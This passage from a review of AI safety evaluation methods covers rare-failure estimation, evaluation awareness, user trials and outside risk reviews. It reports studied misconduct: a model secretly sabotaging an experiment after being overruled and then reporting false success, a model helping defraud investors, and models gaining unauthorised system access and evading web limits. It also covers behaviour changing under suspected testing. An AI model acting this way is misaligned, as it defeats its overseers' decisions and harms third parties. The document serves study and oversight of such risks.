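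The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 samples are too few to check estimates of probabilities well below one in 10,000. Harmless-looking changes in wording also changed the estimates substantially. In Qwen2.5-7B, one request had an estimated probability of zero and a paraphrase of it had 14%. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

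Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets. Importance sampling also needs access to the model's parameters. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid needing this access by searching an artificial set of prompts for ones that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They warn that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating rates in deployment.

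### Agents in simulations and on real websites

To estimate a failure's probability, researchers have to know what to look for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures by placing models in invented workplaces. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a research agent at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's capacity for introspection. After the project leader overruled the objection, Gemini replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would run normally but change nothing. It then reported success and admitted what it had done only when asked directly.

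Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid it in one run, and ten other models never did. By the calculation above, each of those ten could still hide interference in up to 14% of runs. The other models interfered openly in 2 to 13 of 20 runs. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and removed the record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to him, but refused to falsify the board's minutes.

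These rates don't predict how models will behave in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues were deliberately looking for failures. They adjusted the sabotage scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate in another model may only mean that nobody has found the version that would affect it.

The gap between such stress tests and ordinary use can be large. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model acted destructively in 18 to 25% of coding tests that began with part of its work already written. In Anthropic's logs, the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. The tests and the logs cover different behaviours, so their results don't contradict each other. Rates this low are hard to measure. If a behaviour occurs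 once in a million outputs and a monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, about 99% of the monitor's flags are false, so someone has to check them.

Several incidents in 2026 involved real systems. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Many of the runs may never have offered the opportunity, so this rate does not measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can. A later review, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, adds that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a company's website in four separate runs. The test instructions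 had said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four milder kinds of action. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

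Earlier tests anticipated the general tendency better than the particular actions. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, and its monitoring already counted circumvented restrictions. The summer simulations look less relevant because they concentrated on dramatic conflicts, such as an agent objecting to its employer's plans, whereas most of the October actions look like shortcuts taken to finish ordinary work. To predict those actions, a test would have needed a routine task, a realistic obstacle and an easy way around it. The October actions happened during testing and internal use, so they don't show how often customers would encounter similar behaviour.

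### Evaluation awareness

The models that attacked real companies had instructions saying that the targets were simulated. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also had monitors search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how someone was overseeing or grading it.

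| Measure | Real use | Alignment tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate copy says it is a test | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

In replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Replay is therefore the best-supported way to reduce evaluation awareness, at least for chat. The copy also recognised nearly all ordinary coding and mathematics tests, mainly from their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. Recognising a test need not affect the answer, since a model has little reason to solve an equation differently because it is an exam question.

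There is less evidence on how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. The financial news site Upstox reports that Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic did not think this had hidden important problems, because the company also used interpretability tools and evidence from pilot deployments. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is no clear difference.

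Neither comparison settles the question, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and the runs in which it writes that it suspects a test may differ in other ways. A better experiment would give the model the same task with and without signs of a test. It should allow for changes in both directions, since a model that concludes the situation isn't real may take more risks rather than fewer.

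### Trials with users

Many agent tests use a language model in place of a human user. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, who gave the same customer-service tasks to simulated users and to people in four countries. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones.

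Measuring how AI affects people's work or decisions also requires real users. Logs can show that a user received a wrong answer, but not what the user would have done without AI. A randomised trial estimates this by randomly assigning some people to use AI and others to work without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes what can go wrong in these trials: people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, the developer may update the model halfway through, and participants may know more about AI than most users do.

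Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 40% to 60%. If a quarter of a trial's comparison group secretly uses it, 45% of that group will succeed, and the trial will show a gain of 15 points instead of 20. This error understates the benefit of a useful tool, or the risk in a study of whether AI helps people do something dangerous. A trial also usually covers only one version of a model and one kind of participant, so it may be out of date by the time the results appear.

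### Outside reviews

Developers combine such evidence into overall claims about risk, and outsiders sometimes check them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models to be very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with a review by METR. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's newer claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. But it called the newer report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

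If a model is safe because it can't do enough damage, that conclusion doesn't transfer to a more capable model, even if both get the same results on every propensity test. Evidence that training had made the first model trustworthy might also have applied to its successor.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of human control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other computers). Three of the researchers rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered that property's full range and produced results that apply outside the experiment. A study rated insufficient on any of these counted only as speculative evidence.

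The review rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. However, the review covers models only up to mid-2025. GPT-5.2's ability to recognise tests is newer evidence for situational awareness, but only for one part of it.

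None of the 19 studies got a high rating for how well its results apply outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a study that would earn one. A fully realistic test of autonomous replication, for example, would have to let a model try to copy itself onto real computers. The misconfigured security tests accidentally came close to that realism.
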